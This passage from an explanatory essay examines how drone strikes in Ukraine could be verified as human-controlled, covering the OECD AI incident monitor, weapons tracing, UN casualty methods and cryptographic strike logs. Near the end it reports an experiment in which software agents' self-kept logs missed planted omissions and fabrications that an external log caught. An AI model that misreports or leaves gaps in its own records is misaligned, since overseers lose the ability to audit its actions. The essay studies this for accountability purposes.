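The monitor can also count the same event twice. It adds articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Two weeks after the Times article, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed concern about "reports" of the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026) is a new entry based on his statement. Türk was reacting to press coverage, though the entry looks like a UN finding.

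In another entry, the model used an assumption in place of missing information. OECD's *AI-Guided Drones Cause Mass Destruction in Ukraine-Russia Conflict* (2026) attributes the destruction of over 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026 to AI-assisted interceptors. According to the attached explanation, attack drones are "typically AI-enabled" and the article was about an exhibition. Most drones in this war have had no AI function. The monitor is a convenient index of what newspapers reported and when, but its entries add no evidence beyond the articles, and its totals can't measure how often autonomous drones kill.

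Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that disputed claims can shape weapons purchases and diplomacy long before anyone settles the facts.

### How independent investigators work

Conflict Armament Research, a private organisation that traces weapons, sends teams to document them in person. According to The Record's *Ukraine's drone whisperers*, Ukrainian forces give its investigators the fallen drones they recover, and the investigators work with governments and companies to trace the parts. FlightGlobal reports that in November 2022 a team compared six physical features of drones found in Ukraine, including cabling, labels and motors, and concluded that Iran had made them, though Iran had denied supplying them.

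A later examination shows how precise this method can be. Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes a drone that Ukrainian security forces recovered on 22 April 2023. Its voltage converter carried a manufacturing date between 9 and 15 January, so the drone was built, delivered to Russia and launched within about 14 weeks of the converter's manufacture.

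The investigators saw the drone ten days after its recovery. The delay hardly affects a date stamped on a component, which the manufacturer can confirm. It would matter far more for software, because anyone holding the module during those ten days could have copied, changed or deleted files. The 13 Ukraine studies that Conflict Armament Research lists from May 2022 to February 2024 cover parts, dates and origins, and none examines whether a person controlled a strike. The New York Times cites the organisation's examinations as evidence that Russia is adopting AI-enhanced weapons, but that is also evidence about capability.

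Human rights investigators start with the victims. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine interviews survivors and witnesses, checks their accounts against photographs, video and official records, and visits sites when it can. It counts a casualty once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the harm occurred. The mission can often establish that a short-range drone killed someone, because witnesses see and hear such drones, but witnesses can't tell whether a pilot was watching.

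*Killzone* (2025), a study of Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, includes sections on signs that a pilot has lost control of a drone and on what eyewitnesses can reveal about intent. A drone that follows a cyclist round two corners, for example, looks deliberate, but this kind of inference will become less reliable as more drones carry tracking software, which could produce the same chase.

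Much of the evidence is online. The Berkeley Protocol, first issued in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for investigators who use digital material from public sources. They should examine who posted a file, the file itself and what it depicts. They should also preserve the original and record everyone who handles it. These steps can establish that a strike video is genuine and where it was filmed, but not whether someone pressed a button off camera. For the drone itself, INTERPOL has written a framework for police officers and digital forensics specialists who respond to drone incidents.

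### Sealed records of each strike

Two physicists proposed a way to preserve the missing evidence before most of these drones existed. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option in its software. Altmann later added that even after a clean inspection, an army could quickly upload a different version. They therefore suggested checking attacks afterwards:

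1. The control station records the video that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command.
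4. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation can ask for a particular record and compute the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record.

A second box on the weapon would store the time of firing and receive the control station's code over the link. If the command came before the shot and the code arrived, a link existed at the time.

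This second box is a problem for drones that explode on impact. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, but he leaves the exact rules for later work. Terminal guidance suits this approach quite well, because the pilot marks the target while the link still works. The record of the human decision would be complete before jamming could interfere. A drone launched without a link could supply only its launch orders and settings. These might show that people had chosen a search area and types of object, which would be enough to reveal a breach of a rule requiring a person to pick each target.

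Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is true for a large military drone, but less obviously so for a cheap FPV that flies once. Armies could reduce the cost by putting the tamper-resistant box only at the control station, which survives the attack, but they would lose the independent record of the shot.

The most serious objection is that an army could leave a strike out of its log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents and not weapons, explains that hashes can't prevent this because they protect only the entries in a log. If nobody enters an event, every hash still matches. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a sealed log that agent software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged them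 all.

Inspectors who pick drone strikes at random from an army's own list will never find an unlisted one. To find one, they would have to start from outside evidence, such as a wreck or a death that UN monitors had verified, and ask for the matching record. Altmann's scheme allows this kind of challenge. Even then, the state could deny that the drone was its own or say the crew had lost the record under fire.

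Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An approval in the log doesn't show whether the operator looked at the target or accepted whatever the software proposed. To address part of this problem, they would require a clear, deliberate action for each selection and require commanders to judge targets without relying on machine assessment. The green squares on a Bumblebee's display would make the second requirement hard to meet.

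A newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would track the software. A defence force would register each autonomous system together with the state of its AI model, and approval of a mission plan would leave a cryptographic record. A later check would detect any unapproved change, and the system could then lose its permission to operate. The proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, and its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

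States may prefer a treaty with no checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of regulated weapons had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some rules without verification, such as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But doctors can recognise the injuries those weapons cause, whereas a wound from an autonomous drone looks like one from a piloted drone.

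Altmann sees a lack of political will, not technology, as the main obstacle. He suggests states could begin without a treaty by depositing hashes with an intermediary they trust. Ukraine could use such deposits to support its statement that a person decides on each strike, and would have to open only the records of disputed attacks.
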